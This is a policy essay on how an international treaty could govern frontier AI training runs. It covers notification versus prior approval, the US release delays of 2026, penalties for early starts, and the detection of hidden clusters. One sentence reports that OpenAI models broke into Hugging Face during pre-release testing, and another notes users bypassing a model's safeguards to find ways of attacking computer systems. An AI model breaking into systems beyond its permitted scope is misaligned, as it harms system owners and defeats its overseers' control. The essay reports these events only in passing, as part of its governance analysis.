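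Belfield's figure of one or two runs a year dates from 2024. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in September, though a new release does not always require a new pre-training run. If developers start large runs more often, they will also face application costs and delays more often.

### The release delays of 2026

No government has yet made a frontier developer wait for permission to train. The nearest cases are from June and July 2026, when the US government held back finished models. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary pre-release review of advanced models. The order allowed the government up to 30 days to examine a model and explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing, according to the law firm HSF Kramer.

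Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after reports that users could get around Fable's safeguards and use it to find ways to attack computer systems. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. Because the company could not separate foreign users from Americans, it switched the models off for everyone. The department let a few vetted users return to Mythos on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days.

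HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic had shown the government a preview before release and worked with it to reduce the risks. This did not protect the company from a sudden order, because the review had not ended in a decision that bound the government. Under a treaty, a developer would gain more from waiting for approval if the approval also limited the grounds on which officials could reverse it.

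OpenAI planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but at the government's request it began with a small group of partners, whose names it shared with officials (OpenAI, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, 2026). The Commerce Department approved a wider release after further government testing (Politis, *OpenAI to Launch GPT-5.6 on Thursday After US-Requested Delay*), and the model became broadly available on 9 July, 13 days later than planned.

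| | Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| What the government did | Imposed export controls | Asked for a limited release |
| Dates | 12 to 30 June | 26 June to 9 July |
| Length | 18 days | 13 days |
| Who lost access or had to wait | Existing users worldwide | New customers outside the approved group |

Both companies lost sales, but there is no public estimate of how much either lost. At the $10 million a day assumed for the imagined model, 13 days would be worth $130 million. Customers were hurt too. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the US government and alleged that losing Anthropic's models had significantly harmed its business. OpenAI complained that the limited release kept its best tools from businesses and from people defending computer systems. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted the extensive testing but objected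 to the government "picking the customers", teiss reports.

The approved customers gained a temporary advantage over everyone else. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, describe critics' fear that officials could decide which companies get access to the market, with no published criteria or appeal process. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* warns that a president could hold back one company's model while letting a competitor release its own. Competition was close at the time, with Meta and SpaceXAI both releasing updated models in the week GPT-5.6 became widely available, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

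Secrecy makes such delays more disruptive, because a company can fit a review into its schedule only if it knows the rules. The administration completed its review framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A developer that knew officials would take thirty days could submit the model thirty days before its planned release and lose no time.

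These were delays to the release of finished models, so they are an imperfect guide to what a treaty on training would cost. Developers could use their training chips for the next models while they waited, so the idle-chip part of the formula was close to zero. A wait before training can cost more because it may leave expensive chips unused, but it also protects against dangers that a release rule cannot prevent. For example, the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July did so during testing, before any release.

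### What a delay can prevent

The 13-day wait for GPT-5.6 may have made the model safer. According to Axios, Altman said OpenAI made "many changes" after discussions with the government, and he praised the government's technical ability. This is weak evidence, since he did not say what the changes were or whether they prevented any attacks. OpenAI had planned another two weeks of testing by human experts before general release, so it might have made some of the changes anyway.

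Developers sometimes delay a release voluntarily. OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra to add safety tests, after deciding the model might be able to find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems. A company that delays its own model presumably expects the extra testing to be worth the lost sales. But it has little reason to count harm to people who are not its customers, so it will tend to wait less than would be best for everyone.

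For society, a review is worth its cost if:

reduction in the probability of harm × size of the harm > cost of the review

In the case where other work fills most of the chips but competitors do not wait, the review costs $370 million. If it might prevent a $1 trillion catastrophe, it would justify that cost by reducing the probability by only 0.037 percentage points, or about one in 2,700. If it might instead prevent a $10 billion cyberattack, it would have to reduce the probability by 3.7 percentage points, or about one in 27.

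The developer's loss is also a poor measure of the loss to society. If customers buy a competitor's model during the wait, much of the $10 million a day moves from one company to another. Society does lose when chips sit idle or when no other model can do the same work. For example, if a model could help defenders repair weaknesses in hospital computers, holding it back for a month would leave those hospitals exposed for longer.

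Some supporters of a treaty want delay for its own sake. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets and give up useful AI capabilities, but they accept this because they believe superintelligence could cause human extinction. They would postpone it for decades if necessary. On that view, adding a month to a frontier run is a small benefit even if nobody reads the application. For those who expect most runs to be safe, the month is worthwhile only if it produces something, such as a repaired security system or a better test. They should object most to delays caused by a backlog, which cost the developer money while officials learn nothing about the run.

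## Runs that start before approval arrives

A developer that would lose hundreds of millions of dollars by waiting may start training without permission. Others will break the rules by accident, because a run needs more computation than they planned or because the treaty takes effect during the run. A treaty should distinguish between these cases, since deleting the model may be a fair penalty for deliberate cheating but a harsh one for a miscalculation.

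| Case | Under advance notification | Under prior approval | MIRI's November 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer deliberately starts early | A breach if it has not filed or the notice period is still running | A breach until permission arrives | Approval must come first, but Article IV names no penalty |
| The run outgrows its estimate | The developer corrects its notice | The developer stops at the approved size or applies again | No rule |
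| The run departs from its filing | The developer reports the change | The change needs permission unless officials have already allowed it | The treaty body approves small changes in advance, with no rule for larger ones |
| The run is under way when the treaty takes effect | The developer files a late notice and continues | The run pauses or continues on a temporary permit | No rule |
| Someone discovers an unfiled run | The developer must file and may face a penalty | The run stops until officials approve it | The state reports and halts it, and it resumes only with approval |

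Article IV of the earlier draft on the If Anyone Builds It website has nearly identical clauses on small changes and discovered runs, and the same gaps.

### Deliberate early starts

Starting a run early does more damage under prior approval than under notification, because the model may already exist by the time officials refuse the run. If a notification treaty requires thirty days' notice and the developer starts after ten, officials lose twenty days in which they could have prepared tests or inspected the data center, but they had no power to refuse the run.

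The developer may claim that it is only testing its equipment and that training has not begun. That claim would be hard to defend under the draft by Scher and colleagues, which defines a training run as any process that optimises a model's parameters, including large searches for the best settings. The 100,000 chips in the imagined run would take about four minutes to pass 10^22 FLOP, the threshold where MIRI's approval rule begins.

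The draft's complaint procedure is much slower. A state that suspects a breach notifies the other state, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The three-day translation run could finish before that explanation is due. If the Executive Council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions", which can include military strikes. But the Council acts by consensus, so the United States or China could probably block a finding against itself.

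The draft also does too little to separate minor breaches from grave ones. Under Article II, the parties must presume that a project aims at superintelligence if the treaty body has not authorised it and it violates the limits in Article IV. If those "limits" include the approval rule, a developer that started training its translation model one day before approval would fall under this presumption. Protective actions must be necessary and proportionate, so an attack over a translation model would be hard to justify. Even so, negotiators should confine the presumption to runs above the size limit.

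### Runs that outgrow or depart from their filing

A run can grow for innocent reasons. Hardware faults may force the developer to repeat work, or the developer may add data because the model is still improving when the planned data run out. The EU's notification rule provides for such growth, but MIRI's draft has no procedure for a run that exceeds the estimate in its filing.

Runs that use more compute than expected cause different problems at different sizes. A run that the developer expected to use 9 × 10^21 FLOP needs no filing, but if it passes 10^22, the developer should have reported it before it began and no longer can. A run approved at 10^23 FLOP that reaches 2 × 10^23 is still within the range that inspectors may approve, but Article IV does not settle whether their approval covers the extra training. If a run approved at 9 × 10^23 FLOP passes 10^24, it becomes illegal, even if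 the estimate was honest.

A better rule would approve a maximum amount of compute for each run and require the developer to notify officials when the run reaches, say, 80 percent of it. The hypothetical run would reach that point after about 23 days. If its developer then asked to use 20 percent more compute and the review took 60 days, the run would reach the original maximum on day 29 and the chips would sit idle for 54 days. Developers would therefore request a generous maximum at the outset, and officials would have to judge each run by its maximum size instead of its expected size.

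Inspectors also need to know when a run reaches its maximum. Ansari finds that no chip yet has a built-in meter reliable enough for regulators, so inspectors would have to estimate the total from the hardware. If utilisation were 44 percent instead of the declared 40, the run would use 10 percent more compute than the developer reported. A treaty could tolerate an error of that size for a run in the middle of the permitted range, but not for one slightly below a prohibited level.

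A developer could also extend a model's training through a series of smaller runs. MIRI's draft prohibits post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP, but its definitions leave unclear whether successive runs on the same model are added together. If they are not, ten runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP would add 9 × 10^23 FLOP of training without crossing the limit. Counting training compute cumulatively, as the EU does, would prevent this.

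For changes other than size, MIRI's treaty body approves a set of small modifications before the run, and the developer reports each one it makes. The developer of the translation model might be allowed to replace failed chips, skip corrupted data or adjust the parameters in smaller steps, but probably not to use a new dataset. Article IV does not define "small" or specify what happens after an unlisted change. The safest reading is that the approval no longer covers a run once such a change is made.

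That reading puts a developer in a difficult position if training goes wrong at night and the repair is not on the list. The treaty should always let the developer pause or return to an earlier checkpoint without asking, since neither step makes the model more capable. Under notification, the developer could make the repair and correct its notice. But if it deliberately listed one dataset in the notice and trained on another, officials would have prepared for the wrong dangers, and the treaty should treat the run as unfiled.

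### Runs under way when the treaty takes effect

A notification treaty can easily cover existing runs by giving developers a week or two to file while training continues. An approval treaty has to specify whether those runs must stop. MIRI's draft requires a report "prior to initiation", which is impossible for a run that has already begun.

The draft's definitions make the position less clear. They treat any training of an AI created before the agreement as post-training, which has a stricter limit of 10^23 FLOP, but they don't specify whether a half-trained model counts as an existing AI. Suppose a run of 6 × 10^23 FLOP is half finished when the agreement takes effect. If the partial model counts, the remaining 3 × 10^23 FLOP exceed the limit and the run must end. If it doesn't count, the developer could finish the run with the inspectors' approval. The imagined run of 10^26 FLOP would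 be illegal on either reading, and its chips would use up the post-training allowance in 42 minutes.

Enforcement also begins later than the prohibition. States have 120 days to declare their clusters and move them into monitored facilities, long enough for 100,000 H100 chips to complete four runs of 10^26 FLOP. Scher and colleagues suggest that states could instead declare the largest data centers within ten days and smaller ones in later stages. In ten days, the same chips could still complete about a third of one run, but that is a large improvement over four full runs.

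If developers know when a treaty will take effect, they have a reason to start large runs just before then. Negotiators could discourage this by making the date of signature the cut-off. Runs that began before signature could continue under monitoring while officials reviewed them. Later runs would have to stop when the treaty took effect, because their developers would have started them knowing about the treaty. States would need a list of the runs under way at signature. The notices that MIRI wants the United States and China to exchange before they negotiate limits would provide this list.

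### Runs that someone discovers later

Under MIRI's draft, a state that discovers a run above the "designated thresholds" must report it to the treaty body and halt it if it is still going. The run may resume only with the treaty body's approval. This works well when a government finds an unfiled run on its own territory. But if American intelligence finds one in China, the United States can report it but cannot halt it.

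The United States could then ask for a challenge inspection, a visit to a suspected site at short notice. China could block the inspection in the Executive Council. If China consented, it would have 24 hours to open the site. Officials could search people and vehicles that left in the meantime, but the developer could send a copy of the model over a network.

The clause on discovered runs also does not cover models that have already finished training. It lets the treaty body approve a resumption but does not mention the two inspectors who must sign for an ordinary run. If their signatures were not required, a developer that hid its run could get approval more easily than one that filed. Negotiators should require at least the same approval for resuming a discovered run as for starting an ordinary one.

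Belfield proposes that national regulators halt frontier runs that break set standards, including the duty to announce the run. The developer and the data center responsible could then face sanctions according to their culpability. This is a sensible principle for a treaty too. A developer that rents chips through shell companies and lies about the work deserves most of the blame, and a data center operator that checked its customer carefully deserves little. An operator that ignored obvious signs of a large unfiled run should share the penalty, because otherwise it would have a commercial reason not to look.

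A notification treaty would also need this power to halt runs. If officials could only fine a developer for failing to file, a rich company could pay the fine and keep its run secret. The halt could be short, ending once the developer had filed and the notice period had passed.

### What happens to the model

Halting a run is technically simple. Training proceeds in steps, each processing a batch of data and slightly adjusting the model's parameters, or weights. To halt in an orderly way, the developer finishes the current step, saves a checkpoint and stops the chips. To resume exactly where it left off, it must also save its place in the data and the optimiser's internal records. Cutting the power loses any work since the last checkpoint. With hourly checkpoints, the imagined run would lose at most about $295,000 of chip time.

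Deciding what to do with the checkpoint is harder. A developer that keeps it can continue training elsewhere or use the unfinished model. Officials could freeze the weights by storing an encrypted copy and dividing the key between the two sides. They would also record a digital fingerprint, a short code that is calculated from the file and changes if the file does. If the run later received approval, inspectors could use the fingerprint to confirm that it resumed from the same checkpoint.

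Deletion is more severe and destroys evidence of what the developer did, so officials should examine the model first. Neither method deals with hidden copies, and as Barnett pointed out, nobody can prove that none exist. MIRI's draft requires official oversight and a certificate when a state destroys AI chips, but has no such procedure for weights.

It also does not establish whether a developer may keep work done before approval. A developer that starts early, receives approval later and keeps the model gains the full head start. A fair rule would depend on fault. A developer that honestly underestimated the size of its run could keep the checkpoint if officials approved the larger size, while one that knowingly started early would have to train again from the beginning. The second developer should also be barred from training a new model on the old one's outputs, since distillation could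 recover much of the lost work. Retraining a safe model wastes computation, but letting the developer keep it would reward the early start.

### When starting early pays

A developer that considers only money gains from starting early if:

value of the head start > chance of detection × (penalty + value of the work lost)

In the earlier estimate, a 60-day review delayed the hypothetical run by 32 days. If other work kept most of the chips busy and competitors did not wait, avoiding that delay would be worth about $365 million. If officials deleted the finished model, the developer would lose $207 million of chip time. The table shows the smallest penalty that would cancel the gain from starting early.

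| Chance of detection | Penalty needed if officials delete the model | Penalty needed if the developer keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $158 million | $365 million |
| 50% | $523 million | $730 million |
| 10% | $3.4 billion | $3.7 billion |
| 1% | $36.3 billion | $36.5 billion |

Deleting the model cuts the penalty needed to deter an early start by more than half when detection is certain, but barely changes it when detection is unlikely. When detection is unlikely, improving it helps far more than treating the weights more harshly.

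Fines based on revenue also deter large companies much better than small ones. A fine of 10 percent would cost a company with $20 billion in revenue $2 billion, enough to deter it if the chance of detection were above 17 percent. A start-up with $500 million in revenue would pay $50 million. It would still gain from starting early even if it were certain to lose both the fine and its $207 million of chip time. To deter start-ups like this, the treaty would need another penalty, such as a ban on renting large clusters.

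These figures assume that the developer keeps its head start even if officials catch it, as it would if a fine arrived years later. If officials halt the run in time, the developer loses the head start too, and the $2 billion fine is enough to deter it at a 14 percent chance of detection. But a developer that expects a refusal has much more to gain by hiding its run. If it gained a year of the new model's assumed sales, or $3.65 billion, the chance of detection would have to exceed 62 percent to deter it. Under advance notification, officials don't decide whether a run may start, so a developer gains little by hiding one that breaks no other rule. Prior approval therefore needs better detection than notification does.

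The condition is a poor predictor of how governments will behave. A state that believes it is in a race for military superiority may value a head start far above any fine, and no one can easily collect a fine from it.

### Illumina's purchase of Grail

MedTech Dive reports that in August 2021 the gene-sequencing company Illumina completed its $8 billion purchase of Grail, a developer of cancer tests, a month after the European Commission opened an investigation. EU law forbids companies to complete a merger while the Commission is reviewing it. Prior approval would likewise forbid developers to start a training run while it is under review.

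In July 2023, the Commission fined Illumina about €432 million and Grail a symbolic €1,000. Illumina's fine was the legal maximum of 10 percent of worldwide revenue and more than three times the previous record for such a breach, according to Davis Polk's *European Commission imposes highest ever gun-jumping fine* (2023). The Commission also prohibited the merger and ordered Illumina to undo it.

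The prospect of a fine did not stop Illumina from completing its purchase of Grail without approval. Illumina said it had expected the fine and had been setting money aside for the past year (Proffitt, 2023, *European Commission Levies Record Fines on Illumina, GRAIL Merger*). A competition lawyer quoted in Chemistry World's *EU and US competition authorities object to firms completing merger without approval* thought Illumina had preferred to risk an enormous fine rather than pay Grail a fee for abandoning the deal. Detection was certain, since Illumina announced the purchase itself. The fine was about $480 million, only 6 percent of the purchase price.

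Illumina also had a good legal argument. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Illumina/Grail* explains that the merger was too small for the usual EU or national reviews. The Commission had taken the case under a new policy of accepting referrals from national authorities that could not review a merger themselves. On 3 September 2024, the EU's highest court ruled that the Commission had no jurisdiction. Illumina no longer owed the fine, and three days later the Commission withdrew its decisions, according to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright.

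By then Illumina had given up Grail. According to Stibbe's *Killing three birds with one stone*, it completed the separation on 24 June 2024, after an American appeals court ruled in December 2023. Illumina escaped the fine, but Wilson Sonsini attributes the sale to the Commission's order and calls the court victory over the Commission "somewhat pyrrhic".

The case shows that a company deciding whether to start early will weigh its chance of winning in court as well as its chance of being caught. If Illumina thought it had an even chance of overturning the fine, its expected cost was only €216 million. A treaty should therefore define precisely which runs need approval, and a developer that disputes whether its run is covered should have to argue the point before training. The comparison is limited, however, because Illumina could undo the purchase by separating from Grail, while a developer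 cannot undo training once someone has copied the model.

### Iran and the date of a declaration

Iran's dispute with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) concerns when a state must declare a new nuclear facility. Iran's safeguards agreement requires it to provide design information as early as possible before nuclear material enters the facility. A supplementary rule, Code 3.1, sets a more precise deadline. The IAEA's *Statement by the Legal Adviser* (2009) describes an old version that required the information 180 days before nuclear material arrived and a modified version that requires it as soon as the state decides to build.

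Iran accepted the modified rule in February 2003. The IAEA reported that Iran had first declared two enrichment plants at Natanz to it that month, when both were already under construction. In March 2007 Iran announced that it was returning to the old rule. The IAEA replied that Iran could not change the arrangement alone.

In September 2009 Iran told the IAEA about another enrichment plant, at Fordow near Qom. Inspectors visited the next month and found it at an advanced stage of construction, with room for about 3,000 centrifuges but none installed, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council* (2009). Iran said construction had begun in the second half of 2007 and the plant would operate in 2011, but satellite images suggested that work had resumed in 2006.

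| Version of Code 3.1 | Approximate deadline for declaring Fordow | Iran's notice of September 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Mid-2010 at the earliest | At least nine months early |
| Modified | Late 2007, by Iran's account | About two years late |

President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad called the plant "perfectly legal". Acton (2009) argued in *Iran Violated International Obligations on Qom Facility* that the modified rule still bound Iran, and the agency's head confirmed the violation five days later. The agency also reported that the late declaration had made it less confident that Iran was building no other secret plants.

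It was less clear what consequences the breach should have. Six months before Iran declared Fordow, the agency's legal adviser had concluded that ignoring the modified rule was inconsistent with the supplementary arrangements. But he found it difficult to call this a breach of the safeguards agreement itself, because the agency had accepted the old rule for about 22 years. Even a finding of non-compliance would not oblige the agency's board to take any particular action. In 2010 the Security Council ordered Iran to apply the modified rule (UN Security Council, 2011).

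A declaration is of little use if inspectors cannot check it. On 12 June 2025 Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites that month. Seventeen months later, Iran had still not let inspectors into the plant, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026).

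An AI treaty should put its filing deadline in the main text, state that no party can change it alone and attach a consequence to missing it. It should also define the event the deadline is counted from. "Thirty days before the first update of the model's parameters" is easier to check than "when the developer decides to train", because a company can always claim it had not yet decided. Precision matters more for AI than it did at Fordow because a frontier training run could be over in a month. Inspectors reached the Fordow plant before it could operate, even though they considered the notice two years late.

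### Finding hidden runs

Officials can compare filings with operators' records to find unfiled runs in declared data centers. Belfield describes another method, in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not answer in time may be busy with an unannounced run. The method protects trade secrets because the auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, but it works only on chips the auditor knows about.

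Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into controlling the chips in monitored facilities, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. They conclude that finding hidden chips is the first to fail as the compute needed for a violation falls. Inspectors can watch each known chip however small the forbidden run is, and only a few companies can make new ones. But smaller clusters are harder to find because they use less power, employ fewer people and look more like ordinary buildings.

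A program that searched satellite images identified every data center in its sample that used more than 10 megawatts, roughly the demand of 10,000 H100 chips, but missed all four smaller ones. Sales and company records help but leave large gaps. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners, and Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million would remain unaccounted for after further work. Those chips are probably scattered among many owners, but the records alone cannot rule out a large hidden cluster.

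Concealment makes the search harder. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 H100 chips, although they think the largest would be difficult to hide. At 40 percent utilisation, 10,000 chips could complete the imagined run in about 290 days. Whistleblowers may be the best source of information about such a site, because staff may know things that satellite images cannot show. MIRI's draft forbids retaliation against whistleblowers and requires states to offer them asylum.

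Technical progress will steadily shrink the clusters that officials must find. If the compute needed to train a given model falls threefold each year, the rate MIRI cites, a model that now takes a month to train on 100,000 chips will need 10,000 chips in about two years and 1,000 in about four. Satellites can usually find clusters of 100,000 or 10,000 chips if nobody hides them, but probably not a cluster of 1,000.

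Notification and approval rules both depend on finding undeclared clusters, because developers could use them to train without giving notice or waiting for approval. If states track new chips from the factory, they mainly have to find chips made before the treaty begins. They could start looking for these before agreeing on whether to require notice or approval.
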